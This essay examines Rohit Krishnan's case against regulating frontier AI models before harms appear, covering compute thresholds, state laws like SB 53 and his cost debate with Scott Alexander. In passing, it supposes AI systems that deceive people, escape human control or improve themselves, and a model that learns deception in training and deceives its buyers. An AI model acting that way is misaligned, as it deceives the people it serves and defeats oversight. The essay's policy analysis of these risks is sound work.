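# Rohit Krishnan's case against regulating frontier AI models before harms appear

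## What does Krishnan argue, and against which proposals?

Rohit Krishnan is an engineer and economist who writes *Strange Loop Canon*, a newsletter about technology and economics. He has run a hedge fund, worked as a venture capitalist and built startups, and now works on AI products. Freethink, an online magazine that publishes his essays, lists him as chief product officer of the software company Bodo.ai. Since 2022 he has written about how much to fear frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and why governments should be slow to regulate them.

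At its strongest, Krishnan's argument is that safety rules have worked where people knew what they were guarding against. In his late 2022 essay *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it*, he wrote that the catastrophe was clear beforehand with pathogens and nuclear materials, and the only discussion was about how to make it less likely. Nobody can describe an AI catastrophe that way, so anyone writing a rule today has to guess what it should prevent. The drawbacks of regulation are easier to foresee. Reviews and approvals slow a company down by more than their direct expense suggests, and rules tend to expand over time and seldom go away, a tendency known as the regulatory ratchet. Developers already have reasons to fix faults, since nobody buys a product that fails, and a government can still act once a failure has shown where the trouble lies. In *Contra Scott on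 AI safety and the race with China*, Krishnan stated the resulting standard in an investor's terms, saying that it is better to do without a rule unless it is highly specific and its return is directly visible.

A rule can meet that standard. Krishnan does not argue that AI is harmless, and by late 2025 he was naming kinds of regulation he thought could help.

### Rules on models and rules on uses

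Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, treat the central question of frontier AI policy as whether the law should regulate AI models themselves or what people do with them. A model-level rule imposes a legal duty on whoever trains or holds a model, whatever anyone uses it for. A use-based rule applies to a particular application, such as hiring or medical diagnosis.

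Suppose a company trains a very large model, and a recruitment firm builds a product on it. Under a model-level rule, the company might have to report its safety tests to the government, even if no customer ever uses the model. A use-based rule would apply only once the recruitment firm's software starts ranking applicants, when the firm might have to check it for discrimination. The American executive order of October 2023 contained a model-level rule. Colorado's legislature passed a use-based law in 2024 against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan.

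Model-level rules need a way to identify the models they cover, and most have used a compute threshold, a quantity of training computation above which the rule applies. The usual figure is 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations needed to train a language model as six times the number of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of data would need 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or just over 10^26. Thresholds appeal to regulators because a developer can do this calculation before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests further legal uses for the number, such as evidence in a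 lawsuit that a developer could have foreseen a harm.

Crossing a threshold can trigger anything from a requirement to file a form to a ban. Licensing is near the strict end, because the developer needs the government's permission before training or releasing a model.

A rule is precautionary if a government adopts it to prevent a harm that it thinks possible but nobody has yet observed. Many model-level rules are precautionary, but a rule can be either one without being the other. A ban on language models in air traffic control, passed before any accident, would be precautionary and use-based. A rule requiring developers to guard their models against a kind of theft that had already happened would be model-level but not precautionary.

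Krishnan objects to rules whose purpose and payoff nobody has spelled out, whether they apply to models or to uses. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, and Jim Fan, a researcher at the chipmaker Nvidia, both said that the right place to regulate AI is the application layer, in responses to the executive order that Mowshowitz (2023) collected in *Reactions to the Executive Order*. Krishnan's essays share their dislike of compute thresholds but do not lay down that rule, and he is wary of several use-based laws too. In his late-2025 essay, he lists Colorado's act beside a Washington bill on deepfakes and a Utah law that makes chatbots disclose that they are AI, and complains that each demands a different kind of compliance.

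### The proposals of 2023

Four documents and speeches from 2023 set the terms of the debate, and they asked for very different things.

In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, and independent experts would audit compliance. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. The laboratories kept training, and no government intervened. A later section covers the arguments for and against a pause.

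Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the case for licensing on May 16, a date that Wheeler (2023) gives for Altman's testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Altman asked Congress to set up an agency that would license AI projects beyond a given level of capability and could withdraw the licence from a company that broke safety standards. According to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said much the same soon afterwards. The European Union was then working on a law of another sort. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* drew the contrast at the time: the European proposal mainly covered consumer-facing applications, while Altman wanted to license the underlying models. (The act that the EU adopted in 2024 did both, with extra duties for general-purpose models above 10^25 operations.)

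In July 2023, researchers from universities, policy institutes and AI companies set out a fuller scheme in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek et al., 2023). They gave three reasons why the most capable models are hard to govern: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and models spread easily. They proposed three measures in response. First, experts and officials would write safety standards for developers. The suggested standards included risk assessments before release, outside scrutiny, and monitoring afterwards. Second, developers would register and report to the government, so that regulators knew what was being developed. Third, the government would make developers comply, possibly by giving a regulator enforcement powers or, later, through licensing.

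President Joe Biden's executive order of October 30 adopted only the reporting part. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the federal government about the training run, how it protected the model's weights (the parameters that make up the finished model) and the results of its red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out how it fails. A lower threshold applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. As Mowshowitz observed, the order contained no licensing or liability rules, and most of its text requested government reports. Samuel Hammond, an economist whose reaction Mowshowitz quoted, called the threshold "the light-touch approach" and pointed out that no company had yet trained a model that large. President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

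The three proposals differ in how much they would restrict developers. The letter would have paused the work, Altman's agency could have refused permission for it, and the executive order let a company train any model as long as it filed the required reports. An objection to one proposal may not apply to another, so it helps to identify which proposal each of Krishnan's criticisms addresses.

### How the position developed

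Krishnan's 2022 essay was about the danger of AI and hardly touched on law. He modelled his argument on the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake used to break the question of how many alien civilisations we might detect into a string of factors. Krishnan's version multiplies nine probabilities. The AI would have to be really intelligent, have its own goals, be able to act in the world, be uncontrollable, be unique (with no rival AIs to check it), have an alien morality, improve itself, deceive people, and develop fast. He argued that if any one of these were missing, people would probably have the means or the time to cope.

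Multiplying nine probabilities quickly lowers the result, which is also very sensitive to the inputs. If each factor has a probability of 50 per cent, the product is about 0.2 per cent; at 90 per cent each, it is 39 per cent. Krishnan's own result was much lower than most published estimates. The weak point is that he treated the factors as independent. A very intelligent system is more likely to be good at deception and self-improvement as well, and when factors rise together, multiplying their separate probabilities gives too low a figure. Krishnan acknowledged this and granted that in extreme cases the correlations go to one, but he was not very worried, since anyone filling in the numbers could adjust for it. He also said that writing out the list had made him "vastly more sympathetic" to people who worry about AI safety, a concern he had at first thought rather silly.

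This doubt about danger led Krishnan to oppose the rules proposed in 2023. His essay *4 dangers of artificial intelligence* sorts the fears by type (technical failure, misuse, side effects on society, and AI acting harmfully by itself) and by whether they were true already, might be true in the medium term, or might be true much later. He complained that people kept applying remedies for one part of this grid to another. His example of a solution for later was "an FDA for AI". The US Food and Drug Administration has to approve a drug before anyone can sell it, so his target is recognisably licensing. The essay names neither Altman nor the open letter, but it says incumbents were asking for regulation because it makes "the perfect moat" against competitors.

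Krishnan thinks regulation should follow observed harm, and his clearest example is the response to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading programs helped send American share prices plunging and back up again within minutes. Afterwards regulators brought in circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far, and made markets more transparent. Krishnan thinks widespread AI could produce similar accidents, and he expects people to find the remedy in the same way, by seeing how the system failed. How well that works depends on whether people can recover from the first failure, as they did in 2010.

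Few sources record what Krishnan argued in 2024. He had published a book, *Building God*, in 2023, and he discussed it in February 2024 on a podcast episode, *Rohit Krishnan — Demystifying AI (EP. 201)* (2024). The show notes list regulation and the flash-crash scenario among the topics but don't include his answers.

In *Governing AGI* (2025), Krishnan looked back on the model-level rules as a failed experiment. He described Washington's early efforts as "crude thresholds and onerous paperwork" and said that they had run into trouble because nobody could measure or enforce compliance. Developers had meanwhile "zoomed by" the 10^26 line. Some of this history is oversimplified. Of the three initiatives he lists, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (2022) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework (2023) were voluntary guidance, and only the executive order placed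 a duty on developers. That duty ended because a new president revoked the order, which is little evidence of whether companies could have complied. Passing 10^26 operations also broke no rule. It was the point at which a company had to start reporting, so the order's drafters expected models to cross it. The crossing does count against anyone who thought 10^26 marked the edge of catastrophe, and Krishnan used it that way in another 2025 essay, *The AI vibe shift*, where he called the line the "supposed threshold of danger".

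*Governing AGI* ends less dismissively than it begins. Krishnan writes that the central problem is how to handle the concentrated power that AI will bring. He leaves open whether the United States should have federal AI laws, what they should contain, and how responsible a model's creator should be for what the model does.

His most developed statement on regulation came late in 2025, in his reply to Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who had argued that safety rules would not make America lose its lead over China. Krishnan advised people to stop being for or against AI safety regulation in general and to "be specific about which regulation and why". He accepted that the law could help with transparency, whistleblower protection and red-teaming before release, and he thought the embargo on selling advanced chips to China was probably good. His acceptance was somewhat grudging. Earlier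 in the essay he asked what red-teaming is supposed to be for and admitted he was unsure what whistleblowers would report.

Krishnan came to distinguish more carefully between rules, but his view of the danger barely changed. In *The AI vibe shift* he still counted himself among those who find the idea of AI as an existential threat "fanciful and not backed by evidence". He wrote all of these essays before the events of 2026, so they are not his verdict on those events.

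### The state laws that followed

Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, and the states have acted first. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe and keep the ability to shut a model down. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, told Lawfare that it grew out of dinners and salons with AI experts, some of whom were uneasy about relying on the laboratories' non-binding pledges. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Wiener then introduced a less demanding one, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025.

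SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes similar duties for developers above the same revenue threshold, with 72 hours to report an incident and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027 and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar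 on Frontier AI*.

The revenue test brings these laws partway towards Ball and Ramakrishnan's recommendation to regulate large AI developers as organisations rather than regulate particular models and uses. The laws are also much closer to the 2023 executive order than to the agency Altman proposed, because California and New York require developers to disclose what they are doing but not to get permission to train a model.

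SB 53 fits fairly well with Krishnan's late-2025 list of what regulation could usefully provide. It includes two items on that list, transparency and whistleblower protection, and it defines the harm it targets as a single incident in which a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. It is still precautionary, because no such incident had happened when California passed it. Krishnan's reply to Alexander discusses four other state measures but not SB 53, so we can only infer whether he would consider a law like this specific enough.

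## Why regulate known harms and not models?

Krishnan's case against early rules starts with the claim that a useful rule has to specify a harm, since otherwise nobody can tell whether the rule is working. But people learn what harms a new technology causes mostly by using it. Lawmakers who write a rule before the technology is in wide use therefore have to guess what to prevent, and the rule may do nothing about the harms that occur.

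Krishnan made most of this argument in his 2022 essay on how to make AI safe, and applied it to regulation in later essays. His main example is social media. He wrote that nobody could have fixed its horrors before it existed, just as nobody could have worked out online safety before the internet became cheap and popular. He expected the same to be true of AI, and saw "almost no chance" of a solution unless people tinker with the tools as they build them. He compared reasoning about the dangers beforehand to doing anthropology on a species that does not exist yet.

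In the same essay, Krishnan multiplies nine probabilities in what he calls the "Strange equation". These probabilities also matter for regulation, though he doesn't say so explicitly, because they call for different remedies. Lawmakers who can't tell which ones are high don't know whether, for example, to test models for deception or to stop one company from getting far ahead.

The comparison with pathogens and nuclear materials helps Krishnan's case less than it seems to, because people can know what a catastrophe would look like without having seen one. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on precautions for moving genes between organisms before anyone had fallen ill from such an experiment. They could describe what they feared, a microbe with dangerous new genes escaping from a laboratory, well enough to choose containment measures.

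Some fears about AI are specific. People can describe and test for a model that helps an amateur make a pathogen. An AI that pursues its own goals and escapes human control is much harder to define, because this could happen in so many ways. Krishnan noted that people who fear this outcome sometimes talk about summoning a demon. His argument is strong against a rule meant to prevent something so vague, but weak against a rule about pathogens.

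Krishnan thought AI's development involved a great deal of Knightian uncertainty, the economists' term for uncertainty that nobody can put odds on. If he is right, nobody can be confident about whether the danger is large or small, and he conceded that no one can prove a dangerous AI won't arrive. To argue from this uncertainty that regulators should wait, he has to add that early rules have serious drawbacks and that a later rule would still come in time.

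Dean Ball makes a similar argument but puts more emphasis on how hard it is to undo a mistake. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that "we just don't know enough yet" about the technology or its economics. Ball fears that lawmakers will write rules against rogue AI when the real problem turns out to be concentrated power, and that society will then be stuck with those rules.

### The encryption precedent

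In *Governing AGI*, Krishnan supports the argument with a case from the 1990s, when the United States limited exported software to 40-bit encryption keys to keep strong cryptography from reaching foreigners. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, so a computer that tries a million keys a second gets through all of them in under 13 days. Krishnan writes that software companies didn't want to maintain separate versions for Americans and everyone else, so the weak standard became the global default, which made Americans less secure too.

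The rule backfired because lawmakers misjudged how companies would respond, even though they knew exactly what harm they wanted to prevent. The case suggests that, with AI too, a government can know the harm and still write a bad rule. That supports Krishnan's general caution about technology regulation, but it also makes his preferred approach of regulating after a harm appears look less reliable.

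Like a compute threshold, the export limit was also a fixed number in a field where computers kept getting faster. Each doubling of their speed offset the protection provided by one bit of the key.

### Have models "zoomed by" the threshold?

Krishnan says developers have "zoomed by" 10^26 operations. It is easy to check this roughly, but the details are hard to confirm because most developers don't publish how much computation they use.

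Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, reports in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) that the first model to cross the line was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025. Epoch estimates that Grok-3 used 4.6 × 10^26 operations. Its list of individual models, which runs to about the middle of that year, has only one other model with an estimate above the line, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, and Epoch labels that figure speculative. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is below the line, at 6.4 × 10^25. Epoch inferred that figure from benchmark scores, and when it tried this method on models whose computation it knew, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size would be enough to put GPT-4.5 above the line.

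When Krishnan wrote, one company had clearly passed the threshold, and it was uncertain whether the others had. His claim has held up well since, though. Epoch AI now lists Grok 4's training run as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, and estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 17 months. An informal calculation in *My picture of the present in AI*, on the forum LessWrong, gives about 10^27 for two newer models, Mythos and Spud. It assumes 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent in Amazon chips, running for three months at 40 per cent of their capacity.

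Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with plausible extremes of 10 and 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Regulators would have to oversee all of them or keep raising the threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, has argued that they might need to lower it. As algorithms improve, the same 10^26 operations produce a more capable and therefore possibly more dangerous model. A single threshold can't both keep the number of regulated models manageable and cover models that may be dangerous despite using fewer operations.

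More importantly, the threshold has become a worse guide to what a model can do. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) traces the threshold's appeal to the years when developers improved models mainly by scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Adding computation and data improved models roughly predictably, and only a few rich companies could afford to do it. Regulators could therefore see which companies were approaching the frontier and roughly how capable their models would be.

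In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before it answers and does better when it has more time to think. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding and almost certainly fell below 10^26. Grok 4 is an example of the opposite error. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that it had more pretraining data than any model before it, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than the smaller GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

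Krishnan's complaint that the early rules had no agreed measurements also holds up fairly well, because computation is harder to count than it sounds. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether to count the computation behind training data that one model writes for another, whether a failed run restarted from a checkpoint should count twice, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. They think a law could answer these questions, but they expect states to answer them differently, so one state's law could cover a model that a similar law in a neighboring state did not.

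They also explain why lawmakers can't easily base the rules on dangerous properties instead of the amount of training computation. If a law applied only to models with dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for them. No one has yet found a feature of models that predicts danger better than training computation does.

How much these flaws matter depends on what a developer must do when a model crosses the threshold. Under a licensing scheme, a badly drawn threshold could delay a harmless model for months. Under a reporting rule like the one in the 2023 executive order, Mowshowitz thought the developer of an obviously safe system could comply by writing a few lines about its computation and standard tests. Missing a dangerous model is a failure under either kind of rule, and o1-mini is evidence that a threshold based on training computation would miss some capable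 models.

### Can a government regulate the uses instead?

Ng and Fan wanted governments to regulate applications. Mowshowitz answers that a sufficiently capable model implies its applications, because once it is widely available, somebody will do whatever can be done with it. He thinks this is clearest with open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. A law against a particular use won't stop somebody who is willing to break it, and the developer can't take back a model that people have already downloaded.

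He adds that policing uses would take more surveillance than policing training. Regulators would have to check every command anyone gives a sufficiently general model to catch a forbidden use, whereas they can police training by monitoring only large concentrations of computing power.

This argument is persuasive for secret uses and much less so for commercial ones. A state can enforce a discrimination law against a recruitment firm by auditing the firm, without reading the public's prompts, but it cannot audit somebody designing a pathogen at home. The advantage of monitoring training will also shrink if large runs multiply as Epoch projects. The whole argument depends on the words "sufficiently capable", and Krishnan complained in 2022 that many stories of AI catastrophe assume such sophisticated machines that they beg the question.

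Samuel Hammond, the economist who called the executive order's threshold light-touch, starts from much the same uncertainty as Krishnan but reaches a different conclusion. He argues that new abilities are hard to predict and that nobody can regulate them use by use, because a list of uses leaves out any that its drafters didn't foresee. He thinks this makes it more important to identify the most advanced developers and see what they are building.

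In his *Ninety-five theses on AI*, Hammond calls most proposed AI rules ill-conceived or premature, and he thinks it unwise to write comprehensive statutes while the basic categories are still changing. Yet he defends safety testing and disclosure for training runs that cost over $100 million, and he values the executive order's use of emergency powers because it kept options open. He sees uncertainty as a reason to collect information now, while Krishnan sees it mainly as a reason to hold off. I expect a reader's position to depend mostly on which of these responses they find more convincing.

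Ball and Ramakrishnan object to use-based rules on more practical grounds. If a model learns to deceive people during training, a business that later buys access to it usually can't tell, and may itself be deceived. They also doubt that use-based laws are less burdensome. HB 1709, a Texas bill under consideration until March 2025, would have required impact assessments for AI that materially affected someone's access to a job. Its definition of a decision was so broad that a company might have needed an assessment before advertising a vacancy on social media, because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advert.

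### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company, which avoids the choice between a threshold for models and a list of uses. Their illustrative law would apply to any developer spending more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. Companies change more slowly than models, and a legislator with no technical training can understand a budget. The law could also deal with dangers that aren't features of any single model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems or a foreign government stealing an algorithm.

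They compare this with American financial regulation, which often applies to institutions rather than individual products because the products change quickly and a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulators assess products one by one, which works better when a product changes little after it leaves the factory.

A spending test has its own gap, because it would not cover a small company that discovered how to build a dangerous model for $200 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect automated research might make training more efficient, and those gains could lower the cost of reaching the frontier. The gap is narrow for now, since they count only five to ten American firms at the frontier.

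Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal also weakens the argument from ignorance, because they say the main task of frontier regulation, at least for now, may be to find out what the risks are. The drafters of such a law wouldn't need to know the harm beforehand, but they would still need to know which information is worth having. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave the law's specific duties open.

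### What unites Krishnan's judgements?

Krishnan's late-2025 essay doesn't fit the slogan "regulate uses, not models", and it doesn't quite fit "regulate known harms" either. People knew about discrimination in hiring long before language models, so Colorado's law should easily meet the known-harms standard. Krishnan still objects to it because the state laws make such different demands.

Here Krishnan objects to the patchwork of laws more than to any single one. He calls many of the proposals sensible in isolation. Another law he lists, California's AB 2013, makes developers disclose their training data, and later in the essay he cites training data as an area where regulation could usefully increase transparency.

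His other doubts are mostly about measurement. He asks how anyone would measure bias, or sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter its user. On chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, he seems to be asking how a test would separate a model's specific contribution to making a weapon from its general increase in ability. So he might not accept a rule even for pathogens, where people can name the harm.

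The measures Krishnan does see value in (red-teaming, whistleblower protection and transparency) all produce information. Testers can discover a fault that no legislator thought of, and an employee can report one. Seeking information makes sense if the problem is ignorance, and it is close to what Krishnan meant in 2022 by learning from the tools, except that outsiders learn too. He doesn't state this as a principle, so it is only the interpretation that best explains his list.

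Chip embargoes, which Krishnan calls probably good, don't fit his argument, since they produce no information about what models do. They meet his investor's standard fairly well, because the government can say which chips it is withholding and from whom. He also cites a visible effect. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, has said that access to chips is his biggest barrier. But Krishnan thinks the embargo helps the Chinese chipmaker Huawei, and in *Governing AGI* he warned that constraining hardware means becoming "far more draconian than we would like".

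Most of these cases fit a cost-benefit test that puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the rule. Krishnan says as much when he describes his approach as an economist's and asks people to specify which possible futures a rule is supposed to protect. Whistleblower protection is the exception, since he supports it while admitting he isn't sure what employees would report. Perhaps he supports it because it imposes little burden. But then he should have been more sympathetic to the executive order's reporting rule, which was also a way to get information from companies without banning anything, unless the rule really did require the "onerous paperwork" he describes.

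## What would early regulation cost, and who would pay?

Krishnan and Scott Alexander debated how onerous such paperwork would be in late 2025. Both accepted that safety rules might add 1 or 2 per cent to a developer's costs, but they disagreed about whether a percentage of costs is the right measure.

Alexander (2025), in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, estimated the cost of laws like SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Most of their requirements, such as publishing a safety policy, are cheap to meet, and he concentrated on the cost of testing whether a model could help someone attack infrastructure or make a biological weapon. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already run similar tests, and he guessed that they spend about $5 million and $15 million a year respectively. He allowed $25 million for a company that pays higher salaries. He expected GPT-6 to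 cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add 0.1 per cent. People who work at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested multiplying his estimate by ten, which would bring it to 1 per cent. He added perhaps another 1 per cent for outside audits and a way to verify where chips are, which safety advocates will probably ask for next.

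### Is friction a tax or a speed limit?

Krishnan replied that the calculation holds only if a company can keep safety testing separate from its other work, which he thinks no organisation can do. Reviews and approvals slow down everyone who has to wait for them, an effect he calls coordination friction. His example is Facebook, where about 2,000 of 80,000 employees, or 2.5 per cent, work in the legal department, but he thinks the strain on the business is far greater than that share suggests. He also suspects that compliance work would put off the brilliant 22-year-olds whom AI companies want to hire.

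Alexander answered that this was double counting, because he had already multiplied by ten to cover complexity, staff and delay. Krishnan accepted 1–2 per cent as an insider's estimate of the extra cost, but said Alexander was treating friction as a tax, while he himself saw it as a structural limit on how fast a company can move.

Alexander is right about the double counting if the people he asked thought of delay as Krishnan does, but they may not have. Someone asked to estimate the cost of a delay might include the salaries and idle chips and leave out the value of having the next model sooner. Krishnan offers no number of his own. The Facebook example gives the size of the legal department, but not how much faster the company would move without it. Legal departments also handle contracts, patents and lawsuits that no AI rule would affect. And Krishnan grants that Facebook presumably thinks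 its lawyers prevent enough trouble to justify the slowdown.

Environmental law provides better evidence for Krishnan. American federal agencies must write an environmental impact statement before they take major actions that significantly affect the environment. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) cites a 2014 government report that estimated that the average statement cost between $250,000 and $2 million and took 1,675 days, or more than four and a half years. On a large project, the delay matters much more than the money. O'Keefe and Frazier also cite an estimate that the average firm spends 1.34 per cent of its labour costs on regulatory tasks, and warn that the lost opportunities may be much larger over time because growth compounds.

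A rule on frontier models would work like an environmental review only if people had to stop work while they waited for it. For example, using invented numbers, if a company releases a model every 26 weeks and a law adds a two-week review, the cycle grows to 28 weeks, or 7.7 per cent longer, if the engineers stop until the review ends. It stays at 26 weeks if they work on the next model in the meantime. The reviewers' salaries are the same either way, so nobody could tell from the company's accounts which had happened.

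To settle the argument, somebody would need to record how long finished models wait for legally required approval, compare release schedules before and after the law took effect, and subtract the delays that companies would have chosen anyway. Anthropic, for example, has imposed a 14-day wait on itself to try out the legal "speed limit" that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants for AI that builds the next AI, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026).

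The estimates published so far mostly count hours of work. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several language models to read the RAISE bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. AEI, the think tank that published the article, also reports a similar exercise on a federal reporting rule for AI developers. The official estimate was 333 hours, while Claude estimated 1,140, Grok 380 and ChatGPT 280. AEI infers that official figures are systematically too low, although ChatGPT's first-year figure was below the official one.

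At an assumed $200 an hour, Rinehart's highest figure comes to $562,000, or about 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that takes in $500 million a year. These figures are forecasts by language models, not records of what anyone has spent under SB 53, and they cover the part of the cost that Krishnan already accepts is small. There is even less evidence on the EU's AI Act. One reader of Krishnan's essay said that complying with the Act mostly means designing and running model tests, which researchers are generally happy to do. If so, Krishnan's worry about recruitment is probably overstated.

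### Would the delay hand China the lead?

Lost time matters most if the United States is in a close race. Alexander thinks America has about ten times as much computing power as China, which he considers worth a lead of one to two years. If safety rules make training 2 per cent more expensive, America's largest model could be about 9.8 times the size of China's instead of ten times. He thinks chip exports matter far more. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, projected that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If America allowed sales of advanced chips to China, it would add only about twice as much.

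Alexander argues that China plans to stay slightly behind on models and win by using AI in factories, robots and weapons. Krishnan finds this too convenient. China leads in electric cars, solar panels and several other technologies, and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has said he believes in superintelligence. The government can also redirect enormous sums quickly once it sees an opportunity, so its present lack of interest may not last. Alexander replies that a government expecting superintelligence soon would not be pushing its AI companies to use inferior Chinese chips. Krishnan thinks it is enough that some of the people building the models believe in it.

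Even fairly large delays would take a long time to erase a lead of one to two years. In the invented example, stopping work for every review adds four weeks to each year's worth of releases. If nothing else changed, America would lose a one-year lead only after 13 years' worth of releases.

The exception is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up their own development and a few weeks might decide who wins. Krishnan's decision tree ends in "Disaster!" when AI improves itself, the race is close and the rules cause a meaningful delay. But he says he doesn't put much weight on recursive self-improvement, at least without human intervention and time to adjust. He therefore considers the scenario in which delay would do the most damage unlikely.

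Krishnan thinks that if AI develops more slowly, success may depend on how quickly businesses adopt it, and Alexander mostly agrees. Alexander says that Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination places "a constant miasma of fear and bureaucracy" over small businesses and nonprofits. The China argument is therefore stronger against some use-based rules than against a law that makes a few large developers publish their safety policies.

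Alexander also thinks safety rules might help America, for instance by making companies protect their models from Chinese spies. Krishnan accepts that this is possible but points out that the companies already have a strong incentive to guard files worth billions of dollars. He also sees little sign that theft explains China's progress.

### 1,024 possible futures

To show how much the answer depends on assumptions, Krishnan listed five uncertainties: how fast AI takes off, how hard it is to align with what people want, how many organisations have the leading capabilities, how much regulation slows developers, and how soon China catches up. He divided each into four levels, which gives 1,024 combinations, and asked Claude to simulate them using starting probabilities it chose itself. He did not suggest that the result was accurate, and said there could be a dozen more uncertainties.

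A simulation like this can show that a conclusion is fragile. If changing one assumption turns a rule from helpful to harmful, anyone who says the rule has almost no downside has to defend that assumption. But the simulation is not evidence about how likely any of these futures is, since Claude supplied the probabilities and nobody checked them against anything. Counting the futures in which regulation does harm doesn't help either. Dividing the hard end of "alignment difficulty" into three levels instead of one would change the count without adding any information about AI.

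Alexander objected to the scoring of the simulation, which had produced a difference of −1.5 per cent. He asked whether a future in which rules slow America by 1 or 2 per cent counted against regulation as heavily as a future in which unregulated AI kills everyone counted for it. He thought regulation was probably neutral or harmful in most futures, but that in some it would prevent extinction or something comparably terrible. He compared giving up that protection for a small gain in speed to picking up pennies in front of a steamroller.

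How much a rule must reduce the risk of catastrophe to be worthwhile depends heavily on how large a loss the catastrophe is assumed to be. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule would reduce the total value AI brings by 1.5 per cent. If a catastrophe would destroy value equal to that total, the rule breaks even when it cuts the probability of catastrophe by 1.5 percentage points. If the loss would be fifty times as large, because a catastrophe would also destroy nearly everything else people value, the rule breaks even with a cut of 0.03 percentage points (0.015 ÷ 50 = 0.0003), or three chances in 10,000.

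Alexander suggested that adding 1 per cent to training costs would probably be worth it to halve the likelihood of a near-term catastrophe. Even at the higher cost in the example, halving the risk would be worthwhile if the risk started above 3 per cent in the first case or 0.06 per cent in the second.

Krishnan replied that Alexander assumes the rules now on offer would reduce the risk, which Krishnan doubts. If a rule doesn't reduce the probability of catastrophe at all, it has no benefit, however bad the catastrophe would be. I think this is his best reply. The laws Alexander defends mostly make companies test, publish and report, so their effect on the risk, which neither writer estimates, depends on what people do with the information.

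A rule could also make things worse. A commenter called Neil argued, below the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog post *In Support of SB 1047*, that if courts judged a developer's precautions by the safety plans companies had filed, every company would copy the others' plans, and all the plans would then share any flaw in one of them.

### Do rules only grow?

A rule that costs 1.5 per cent today may cost more later. Krishnan gives three examples of this regulatory ratchet: financial regulation after 2008, aviation after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Each time, he says, common-sense guardrails created an apparatus that then expanded. He also mentions the "invisible graveyard", FDA critics' term for people who die waiting for drugs that regulators have delayed. Nobody can count these people, so the regulator seldom gets the blame.

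Two of the three examples, financial and aviation rules, are awkward for Krishnan because governments expanded those rules after disasters had made the harm visible, which is when he would rather they acted. Alexander uses the aviation example to argue that governments overreact after a catastrophe, so a small rule now might prevent a much bigger one later.

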